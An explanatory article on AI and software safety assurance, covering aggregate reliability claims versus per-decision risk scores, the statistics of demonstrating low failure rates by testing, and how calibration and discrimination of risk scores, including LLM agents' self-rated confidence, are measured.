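# Per-decision risk scores and aggregate reliability claims in safety assurance

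## Two kinds of safety claim

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft makers do it to get their designs certified, nuclear operators do it for their plants, and AI developers increasingly do it for models that answer questions, write code or act on a user's behalf. Much of the evidence consists of probabilities of failure. Some describe a whole population of uses, such as a system failing once in every thousand decisions. Others describe a single case, such as a particular answer having a 10% chance of being wrong. People easily treat one kind as if it were the other ("it's 99.9% reliable, so this answer is almost certainly fine"), and whether this is harmless depends on facts about the system that the 99.9% figure doesn't include.

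### Failures, decisions and the operational profile

A system *fails* when it does not provide the required service under the stated conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this definition from traditional software engineering to large language models. Someone has to write down the requirement, and a person or program has to judge each output against it. Zhao calls the judging procedure an *oracle* and distinguishes it from the failure itself, because an oracle can miss real failures or mark acceptable outputs as bad.

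The wording of the requirement can matter a great deal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared several models on 90 shared prompts, with 9,000 generations per model, and counted failures under narrower and broader definitions. Some of the broader definitions included gibberish or a failure to refuse. The size of the gap between models depended on the definition used.

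A *decision* is one unit of the system's work that can pass or fail, such as the label on one image, one answer, one action by an AI agent or one whole conversation. Reliability engineers usually call this a "demand". The choice of unit changes the failure rate. For example, if each reply from a support chatbot has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, then about 1% of ten-reply conversations contain a failure.

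The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one of them more often gives it inputs it handles badly. Zhao cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. By simple weighting, a user whose work is nine-tenths like the easier set and one-tenth like the harder set would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

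An *aggregate reliability claim* is a statement about the share of decisions that fail over a defined population of uses. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model that a company accepts only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. The 2.5% has a definite meaning only if the customer population, the unit and the definition of "serious" are all specified.

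A *per-decision risk score* is a numerical estimate, made before the outcome is known, of the chance that a particular decision will fail. It can come from a separate model, the system's own stated confidence or a rule of thumb. Having a score does not guarantee that it is accurate, since anyone can easily assign one.

### The rate is an average of the risks

Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the next input is $x$, which the operational profile supplies, and $r(x)$ for the chance that the decision on $x$ fails. The aggregate failure rate is then

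$$R = \sum_x P(x)\, r(x).$$

The formula weights each input's risk by how often the input occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, with an integral in place of the sum, to define the probability that an image classifier mislabels a random input. There, $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1, since a fixed classifier either gets a given image right or doesn't.

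Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, so their $r(x)$ can lie anywhere in between. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly as a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour. It finds that many queries have a small but non-zero elicitation probability. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can occasionally produce useful instructions for something dangerous.

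If the true risk of each image is 0 or 1, as in the classifier case, a score of 10% means that 10% of the cases the scorer cannot distinguish from this one fail. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses rain forecasts as an example. One good forecaster can put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. A per-decision score is therefore also an average, but over a much smaller group than the whole operational profile, and the group depends on the information available to the scorer.

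An aggregate rate can be calculated by averaging per-decision risks over the operational profile, provided both are accurate. The rate alone does not determine the individual risks, because infinitely many patterns of risk have the same average.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose systems A and B both fail once in 1,000 decisions. A fails only on requests in one rare language, which make up 1% of cases and which an operator can recognise in advance. It fails on 10% of those requests. B fails on 0.1% of cases of every kind.

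| Per million decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the identifiable 1% (10,000 cases) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Failures in the other 99% (990,000 cases) | 0 | 990 |
| Failure rate over all cases | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate after diverting the 1% | 0 | 0.1% |

A and B have the same aggregate claim, and more pass/fail testing won't distinguish them. If a tester draws cases independently from the operational profile and records only pass or fail, each draw fails with probability 0.001 for both systems, so the results have the same distribution. To tell the systems apart, the tester has to record what kind of case each failure was. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) criticizes evaluations of AI agents on these grounds, because an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks gets the same accuracy figure as one that fails equally often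 at random.

The difference matters a lot to an operator who can send some cases to human reviewers. Diverting A's risky 1% removes all 1,000 failures from the system's own output, although the system would have handled 9,000 of the 10,000 diverted cases correctly, and the reviewers will make some mistakes. Diverting any 1% of B's cases removes only about ten failures, and the remaining cases fail as often as before.

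No score helps with B because its failures are, by stipulation, unrelated to anything visible beforehand. In practice, an operator can only say that nobody has found a pattern yet. If someone later noticed that B's failures clustered in long documents, B would turn out to have been more like A.

A also carries a risk that B doesn't. If hard cases grow from 1% to 5% of use, A's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, while B's stays the same. A user who sends only hard cases sees A fail one time in ten. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

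### Releasing a system and acting on an output

Someone deciding whether to release a system needs an aggregate claim, because the decision covers all later uses and what matters is how much failure they will produce in total. A per-decision score is more useful to someone deciding whether to act on a particular output. The average failure rate is their best estimate if they know nothing else about the case, but they often know more.

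Older industries have had to handle both kinds of claim. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) expresses risk as an "average probability per flight hour." This is the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. For a catastrophic condition, the target is on the order of one in a billion.

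Some flights can be much riskier than such an average suggests. In an FAA example, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go undetected. The hidden failure is present 1/1,000 of the time, and the second failure has a probability of one in a million per flight hour. Multiplying these gives an average risk of one in a billion per flight hour, which meets the target. But on a flight that already has the hidden failure, the risk is one in a million per hour, a thousand times the average.

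According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), earlier rules did not prevent certification of an airplane with a hidden failure that one further failure could turn into a catastrophe. The 2024 rule requires applicants to limit the risk that remains once the hidden failure is present, in addition to meeting the limit on average risk. This is still far from scoring each flight, but the FAA has acknowledged that limiting average risk was not enough.

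*Development and Application of an Operational Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a paper on nuclear plant practice at Ontario Power Generation, distinguishes a plant's baseline assessment, which gives its average risk, from the instantaneous assessment, which gives the risk in its current configuration. Staff need the instantaneous assessment to make decisions during maintenance, when equipment is out of service.

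For AI systems, the need for per-decision information probably depends on who, if anyone, checks the output before it has consequences. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but be unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

### Calibration and discrimination

A risk score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means the scores match the failure rates, so 10% of decisions with a score of 10% fail, and likewise for every other score. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank decisions that fail above those that don't.

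If every decision by either system is scored 0.001, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 0.1% of the decisions fail. But they are useless for choosing between cases, because every case has the same score. Gopalan and Hu use this constant forecast to show that calibration does not guarantee usefulness. For B, 0.001 is the best score anyone could give. For A, it leaves out the differences in risk between decisions, even though calibration is perfect for both systems.

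A better score for A is 0.10 on the recognisable 1% and 0 elsewhere. This is also perfectly calibrated, and a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success about 99 times in 100. If a human review costs 1, a failure costs 100, and reviewers catch every failure, an operator with only the constant score expects to lose 0.1 on each unreviewed case. Reviewing therefore never looks worthwhile, and failures cost 100,000 per million decisions. An operator with the better score reviews 10,000 of those million cases, pays 10,000 and has no failures.

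Scores can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If A's risky cases are scored at 0.9 and all the others at 0.5, the ranking is as good as before, but both numbers are badly wrong. This doesn't matter to an operator who only wants the worst 1% of cases reviewed, but one who weighs the cost of a review against the chance of a failure would review everything.

Calibration error can even favor uninformative forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on the measures known before it, a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always predicts the average does at least as well as one who honestly reports the true probabilities, and sometimes better. Accuracy can mislead too. A predictor that called all of A's decisions safe would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no failures. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found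 a milder form of this problem in models that forecast whether an AI agent is heading for a risky action. Most recorded actions were harmless, so overall accuracy could stay fairly high while the forecasts missed a substantial share of the risky cases.

Current AI agents can also improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, rate their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general-assistant tasks, where it had got worse in some of the newest models. The task sets were small (26 and 165 tasks), so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Still, better calibration alone does not show that a model's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

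### How small risks add up

A risk that is negligible for one decision may not be negligible for a deployment. If each decision fails with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent decisions all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a one-in-a-million risk over a million decisions this comes to 63%. Over 100,000 decisions it is about 10%, and over ten million it is above 99.99%. The expected number of failures is simpler, just $n \times p$, which is exactly one in the million-decision case. (The chance is 63% rather than 100% because some runs of a million contain two or three failures and others contain none.)

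Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the risk of failure is one in a million per query, a thousand-query test has about a 0.1% chance of showing any failures, while a billion queries produce about a thousand. A test of that size with no failures therefore provides almost no evidence about a risk that low, and demonstrating such a rate takes far more testing.

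When the risks differ from query to query, Jones and colleagues multiply the separate chances of success, so the chance of at least one failure becomes $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$. If the queries are independent random draws from the operational profile, only the average risk matters, and A and B again have the same 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 decisions. The results can differ when the decisions are not a random draw. For example, ten requests from someone who sends only A's hard cases have a 65% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 1% for any ten requests to B.

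Independence matters just as much. Zhao warns that requests to a language model can share users, retrieved documents and earlier turns of a conversation, so failures may cluster. In the extreme case, a million decisions have a one-in-a-million chance of all failing together and otherwise all succeed. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of seeing any is one in a million, compared with 63% if the decisions were independent.

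## Proving a failure rate by testing

The most direct way to support an aggregate reliability claim is to run the system on many random cases and count the failures. The hoped-for result for a safety-critical system is zero failures, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. This limit gets lower as the number of tests increases.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a tester draws $n$ cases independently from the operational profile and the system passes all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The tester then looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

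$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. A claim of one in a million therefore requires about three million failure-free tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates these numbers for IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Showing with 95% confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 requires 30,000 failure-free demands.

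A system that barely meets its target will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million cases without a failure. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. In practice, developers need a system whose failure rate is about a tenth of the rate they want to claim.

If failures do turn up, the tester can still support the claim with a longer test:

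| Failures seen | Tests needed to claim "below one in a million" (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

These figures assume that the tester chose the length of the test in advance and that nobody changed the system during it. Developers who find a failure normally want to fix it, but the fix changes the system, so the count restarts from zero. Repeated restarts also make it more likely that a system will pass by chance. If the fixes do nothing and the true rate stays at one in a million, each attempt has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, and the chance that at least one of 14 attempts does so is about 51%.

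### Butler and Finelli's test times

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for software that controls aircraft. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. A tester running one unit would expect to wait that long for the first failure. The expected wait would be 114,000 years with ten units and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

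If testers set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, a test that ends at the first failure will still accept a system with ten times the failure rate more than half the time. Reducing that chance to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years on 10,000 units.

A developer might hope to get around this by extrapolating from debugging. As testers find and remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the fall and extends it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, and its logarithm fell roughly along a straight line. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the target is about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which the extended line reaches once 23 bugs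 are removed.

But someone has to find the 23rd bug, which would appear about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, or once in 340,000 years of operation. For the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. So even if the straight line holds to the last bug, the extrapolation doesn't remove the need for testing, and checking whether the line holds would take just as long.

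Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. They explain that bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so debugging leaves those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

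### Do language models escape the problem?

Butler and Finelli did find an exception. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission gives the software 360,000 chances to fail, so each one has to be extraordinarily safe. A slow system has far fewer chances. If $K$ is the number of inputs per hour, $t$ the length of the mission in hours, $P$ the acceptable chance of failure per mission and $R$ the time it takes to test one input, the expected time until a system that just meets the target shows a failure is about

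$$\frac{R\,K\,t}{P}.$$

With $R$ fixed at a tenth of a second and the same target as before, this gives:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They considered these figures optimistic. Slow systems are usually slow because each input takes longer to process. The tester also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

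Language models easily satisfy the first half of this exception. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, as Jones and colleagues noted, so three million test queries are less than 1% of a day's traffic. Even an agent that spends an hour on each task could finish three million tasks in 300 hours if the developer ran 10,000 copies at once. (This is for a claim about each decision. A developer who wanted at most a 10% chance of any failure in a day with a billion decisions would need a rate of about $10^{-10}$, and some 30 billion clean tests.)

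Grading the answers is the harder part of testing. If a person needs one minute to judge each answer, three million answers take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A large company could pay for that, but a one-in-a-billion claim would require 25,000 years of work. Judging an hour of an agent's actions would also take much longer than a minute.

The obvious solution is to have another program do the grading. Its false alarms are less of a problem than the failures it misses. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, three million tests produce about 3,000 false alarms, which a person can check in 50 hours. But a grader that misses a random half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed, since the limit becomes $3/n$ divided by the share of failures it catches. If it misses one type of failure every time, no number of tests will reveal that type. Measuring how many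 failures a grader misses requires a collection of real failures, which are scarce when the system rarely fails.

So language models probably fall under the exception when a program can reliably recognise the failure, such as an agent deleting a protected file. For claims such as "never gives dangerously wrong medical advice", the grader's reliability limits what testing can show long before computing power does.

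### How much prior confidence can help

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what someone should believe after a long clean run. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (a *prior*) and updates it as evidence comes in. Take an observer who starts with no view at all, which they represent by treating every rate as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another $t$ hours at

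$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, we can give even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Giving the same odds for the next billion hours requires a billion hours without a failure.

An observer with a more optimistic prior can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, an observer sees only 1,000 hours without failure and then gives the system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. This observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test added about four percentage points.

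The track record of the development method gives only limited support for such a strong prior. If ten earlier products built the same way all met their targets, and the assessor had no view beforehand, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This leaves an 8% chance of missing the target, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof is also limited, because it covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all of this evidence would help only a little. They thought nobody could demonstrate "ultra-high" dependability in complex software before it had seen a great deal of use. One alternative is to design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such software. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let anyone assume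 that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

Claiming a high probability that the software has no relevant faults, instead of a low failure rate, avoids some of these numbers. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares the two claims using a car model that makes three billion trips over its lifetime. If a critical system fails once in a billion trips, the chance that the whole fleet never has a failure is only 5%. But if there is a 90% chance that the system is fault-free, the chance of no failures is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make. Bertolino and Strigini find such claims plausible only for very simple programs, or for narrow types of failure that somebody has rigorously ruled out. A language model as a whole clearly fits neither case. They also point out that even a short realistic test is worth running,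 because some systems are very unreliable. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a guidance defect that was certain to destroy the mission.

For less extreme targets, prior confidence can usefully reduce the amount of testing needed. An assessor can rarely defend a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence supports, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000.

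The worst case puts the 75% on a rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000. These are the good system least likely to pass the tests and the bad system most likely to pass them. After $n$ clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 under the $3/n$ rule. If the assessor starts at 90% instead of 75%, it takes only 8,300. Starting at 50%, it takes 32,700, so weak prior confidence saves nothing. (The two methods don't mean quite the same thing by 95%. The Bayesian figure is a probability that the claim is true, while the $3/n$ figure says how often a worse system would have failed the test.)

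For a language model, the initial 75% would have to be based on something like the record of earlier models. It isn't clear how far that record applies to a model with new abilities.

### When the tests are not independent

Both methods count each test as a separate piece of evidence. But if a tester makes 1,000 prompts by changing the names in one template, and the model handles them all the same way, the tester has learned about as much as from one prompt.

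Salako and Zhao include doubts like this in the calculation. In their model, a failure can make the next failure more likely, and the assessor assigns a prior probability to this positive dependence. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.000047 if the assessor is sure the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive dependence a 0.35% chance, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

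If test results are extremely dependent, even an unreliable system can easily have a clean run. The tests may all have been easy, or the grader may be unable to recognise the failures. If all the tests pass or fail together, a system with a 10% failure rate has a 90% chance of a clean run, however many tests are run. When failures are independent, a clean run becomes less likely as the number of tests grows, even for a good system. A system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure, but less than a 0.01% chance of passing a million.

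As a result, running more tests without a failure can eventually reduce confidence in the system. If even a good system should have failed about ten times by now and nobody has seen a failure, something may be wrong with the test. A few failures can help, because they rule out the possibility that all the tests pass together, although each one adds a lot to the testing required. The problem goes away if the system might be fault-free, since a perfect system can pass any number of tests. However, Salako and Zhao don't expect software that relies on machine learning, such as the software in autonomous vehicles, to be fault-free.

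Testers can address these doubts by planting known failures among the outputs to see whether the grader catches them, and by sampling prompts one at a time from real use instead of generating them in batches.

### Is software failure random at all?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that software either contains a defect or doesn't, and that it always does the same thing under exactly the same conditions, unlike a mechanical part, which can wear out or break. They object in particular to the assumption that the chance of success is the same on every run.

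For example, a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs. The program may be completely predictable, but nobody knows when it will next receive an input that makes it fail. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list exchange, Littlewood (2015) agreed with Tudor that "it is the environment that is random rather than the software." Language models add a second source of randomness because they usually sample their answers.

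This answers the objection in principle, but not the examples. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, says that Daniels and Tudor never define what counts as one trial. A trial needs a fixed starting state, an input and an outcome, and earlier trials must not affect later ones. The first example no longer applies if the tester resets the counter before each run. If the counter keeps running in real use, a single run is the wrong unit for a trial. For a chatbot, a sensible trial would be a whole conversation from a fresh start. A trial is harder to define for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, because its state keeps changing as someone uses it.

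In the leap-year example, the date is one of the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, call it a textbook mistake to test such a program without sampling all the dates on which people will use it. Applying the $3/n$ rule to the 35,040 test hours as if they were independent gives a limit of about 0.00009 failures per hour. But the test missed 29 February. If the program fails in every hour of that day, and only then, its true rate over four years is 24 in 35,064, or about 0.0007, eight times the limit.

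Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumptions may hold for simple software that keeps no memory of earlier runs. Littlewood and Strigini give a real case, the main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The plant had other protections, so this system only needed a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands, which engineers eventually demonstrated by statistical testing.

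Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate a rate of $10^{-9}$ by testing before a system enters service. Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on strict development standards and formal proof. They point to nearly 30 years in which software built to the main aviation standard never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to meet its requirements. As Littlewood and Strigini reply, this is also a statistical argument, though an informal one. The examples seem to show that testers need to be careful because they can easily get the statistics wrong, but that is a weak reason to give up measuring failure rates.

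### When test inputs differ from real ones

The leap-year program is one case of a more general problem. A test result applies to the operational profile that the tester sampled from, and real use may look different. Suppose a share $q$ of real use is of a kind that the tests never included, and the tests match the rest perfectly. In the worst case the system fails on all of the missing part, so the upper limit becomes

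$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q.$$

If the tests leave out just 0.1% of real use, three million tests without a failure support a limit of about one in 1,000, instead of one in a million. System A from the previous section, for example, failed only on requests in one rare language. A tester who left out that language would never see a failure and, after three million tests, would claim a rate of one in a million, when the true rate is 1,000 times higher.

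The missing part can be hard to spot. Ladkin's 2015 paper describes software with a hidden maintenance mode triggered by a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the operating records, so they show no failures. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see the software fail repeatedly. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

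Ladkin concludes that past and future inputs must have identical distributions. He doubts that anyone could show this for an operating system, because the full sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown almost never repeats. Nearly every conversation with a language model is new too, so testing could establish very little by this standard. But this standard seems stricter than the mathematics requires. The derivation of $3/n$ assumes only that the test cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so future inputs need not have appeared before.

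That condition is still hard to meet. Developers with access to logs can sample real requests to get a good picture of how people have used the current model, but people will probably try new things with a more capable one. Someone deliberately searching for inputs that cause failures isn't drawing from the old profile at all. Even in a stable deployment, showing by sampling that less than one in a million requests falls outside the tested kinds would take about three million real requests, all of them of the tested kinds.

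### Proving part of the input space safe

Testers need far fewer samples if they can prove that most inputs cannot cause a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with testing in this way. In its introductory example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, and small numbers are much more common than large ones. An automatic solver proves that the program can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of use. The tester then samples only from those inputs, and each draw is about 176 times as informative as a draw from all inputs.

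Let $w$ be the share of use that remains unproved and $\tau$ the target failure rate. Since failures can happen only in the unproved part, the failure rate there can be as high as $\tau/w$, and the number of clean tests needed falls from $3/\tau$ to $3w/\tau$. For a target of $10^{-9}$ at 95% confidence, this gives:

| Share of use left unproved | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3 billion |
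| One in a thousand | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3,000 |
| One in a billion or less | None |

Ray and Thakkar calculated this budget but did not run tests at that scale; their experiments used much smaller programs. The calculation also assumes the tester knows the operational profile exactly. The combined method found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 programs, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof. Pure sampling never gave an exact answer, although its typical margin of error was smaller (0.0005, against 0.003 for the combined method). The combined method was far better when failures were rare and confined to a known region. In one such case, it needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program met its target, while pure sampling could not settle the closest cases within 200,000 runs.

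Their tool works on programs that do simple whole-number arithmetic, which is far from proving anything about a language model's answers. But the same calculation could apply to the ordinary software around a model. Suppose the claim is that an agent wrongly deletes a customer's data in fewer than one session in a million, and that its permissions make deletion impossible in all but 0.1% of sessions. If the developer can prove that the permissions work, 3,000 clean tests from that 0.1% would be enough, compared with three million from all sessions. The 0.1% has to be accurate, though. If 1% of sessions actually allowed deletion, the same 3,000 tests would support a claim of only one in 100,000, even if they were a fair sample of those sessions.

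## How a single decision is given a risk score

Three million clean tests put a limit on a system's average failure rate, but they don't help an operator decide which of today's answers to double-check. For that, the operator needs a score for each answer. One way to get it is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A third is to use an *assessor*, a separate model that has learned from the first model's past successes and failures. (People with access to a model's internals can also use the probabilities it assigns to each word, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that customers of frontier models usually can't see these.)

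All of these methods can produce plausible scores that don't distinguish bad answers from good ones, so we need a way to evaluate the scores.

### Measuring how good a score is

For $N$ decisions, let $r_i$ be the risk score of decision $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the decision fails and 0 if it succeeds.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. The tester sorts the decisions into $B$ bins with similar scores. In each bin, the tester compares the average score $\bar r_b$ with the share of decisions that failed, $\bar y_b$. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions $n_b$ in each bin:

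$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar r_b\right|.$$

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) measures discrimination. It takes its name from a graph, but there is an easier way to calculate it. Pair every failure with every success, and count how often the failure has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the failure scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_{\text{fail}} \times n_{\text{success}}}.$$

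A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between score and outcome, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose two scorers, X and Y, rate the same ten decisions, three of which fail:

| Decisions | Outcome | Score from X | Score from Y |
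|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Fail | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Succeed | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | Succeed | 0.2 | 0.3 |

X is perfectly calibrated. Of the five decisions it scores at 0.2, one fails, and of the five it scores at 0.4, two fail, so its ECE is 0. But its AUROC is only 0.62. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a failure and a success, and the failure has the higher score in eight of them and ties in ten, which gives (8 + 10/2)/21 = 13/21. An operator with time to review five decisions would pick the ones at 0.4 and catch two of the three failures, compared with an average of 1.5 from picking five at random.

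Y has a very poor ECE of 0.33 but a perfect AUROC of 1. Its Brier score is 0.11, which is better than X's 0.20. Giving every decision the average risk, 0.3, would produce a Brier score of 0.21, so X is barely better than that.

Y's problem is also much easier to fix. With a *held-out sample* (labelled cases kept out of training), the operator can measure how often decisions at each score failed and use those rates as the new scores. This improves calibration without changing the order of the cases. It can't help X, because it gives every decision scored 0.2 the same new score, including the one that fails. Poor discrimination is therefore usually the more serious defect, at least for an operator who has labelled cases from the same kind of use.

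Ten cases are far too few for a real evaluation. Even if X's scores matched the true risks exactly, ten such decisions would give an expected calibration error of 0 only about 14% of the time.

### Asking the model how sure it is

In the agent study described in the first section, Rabanser and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to ask the agent how confident it is. The general-assistant tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that need web browsing, files and code. The customer-service tasks came from tau-bench, where the agent handles airline customers' bookings and refunds. Each model did each task five times. After each attempt, the researchers showed the agent its whole history and prompted it to consider, for example, whether it had run into errors, then to rate its confidence that it had succeeded from 0 to 100. Dividing this rating by 100 and subtracting the result from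 one gives a risk score.

The tau-bench set had only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look noticeably better calibrated. An agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so grading errors also distort the measurement of risk scores.

Discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench, but all the agents were still badly overconfident there. For most of them, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could improve their accuracy at least a little by dropping the answers they were least sure of, but the newest models were no better at this than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's reactions on tau-bench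 may give agents a hint about how they did, which they don't get when they look something up on the web.

Overconfidence is common in other studies of agents too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed finished attempts at 100 difficult coding tasks and estimated the chance that each had worked. The average estimates were 73% for a GPT model, 77% for a Gemini model and 61% for a Claude model, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Before any work had started, Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so its estimates could barely distinguish one task from another. Asking for an adversarial review reduced the share of failed attempts that got a confident prediction of success from 72% to 45%, which is still high.

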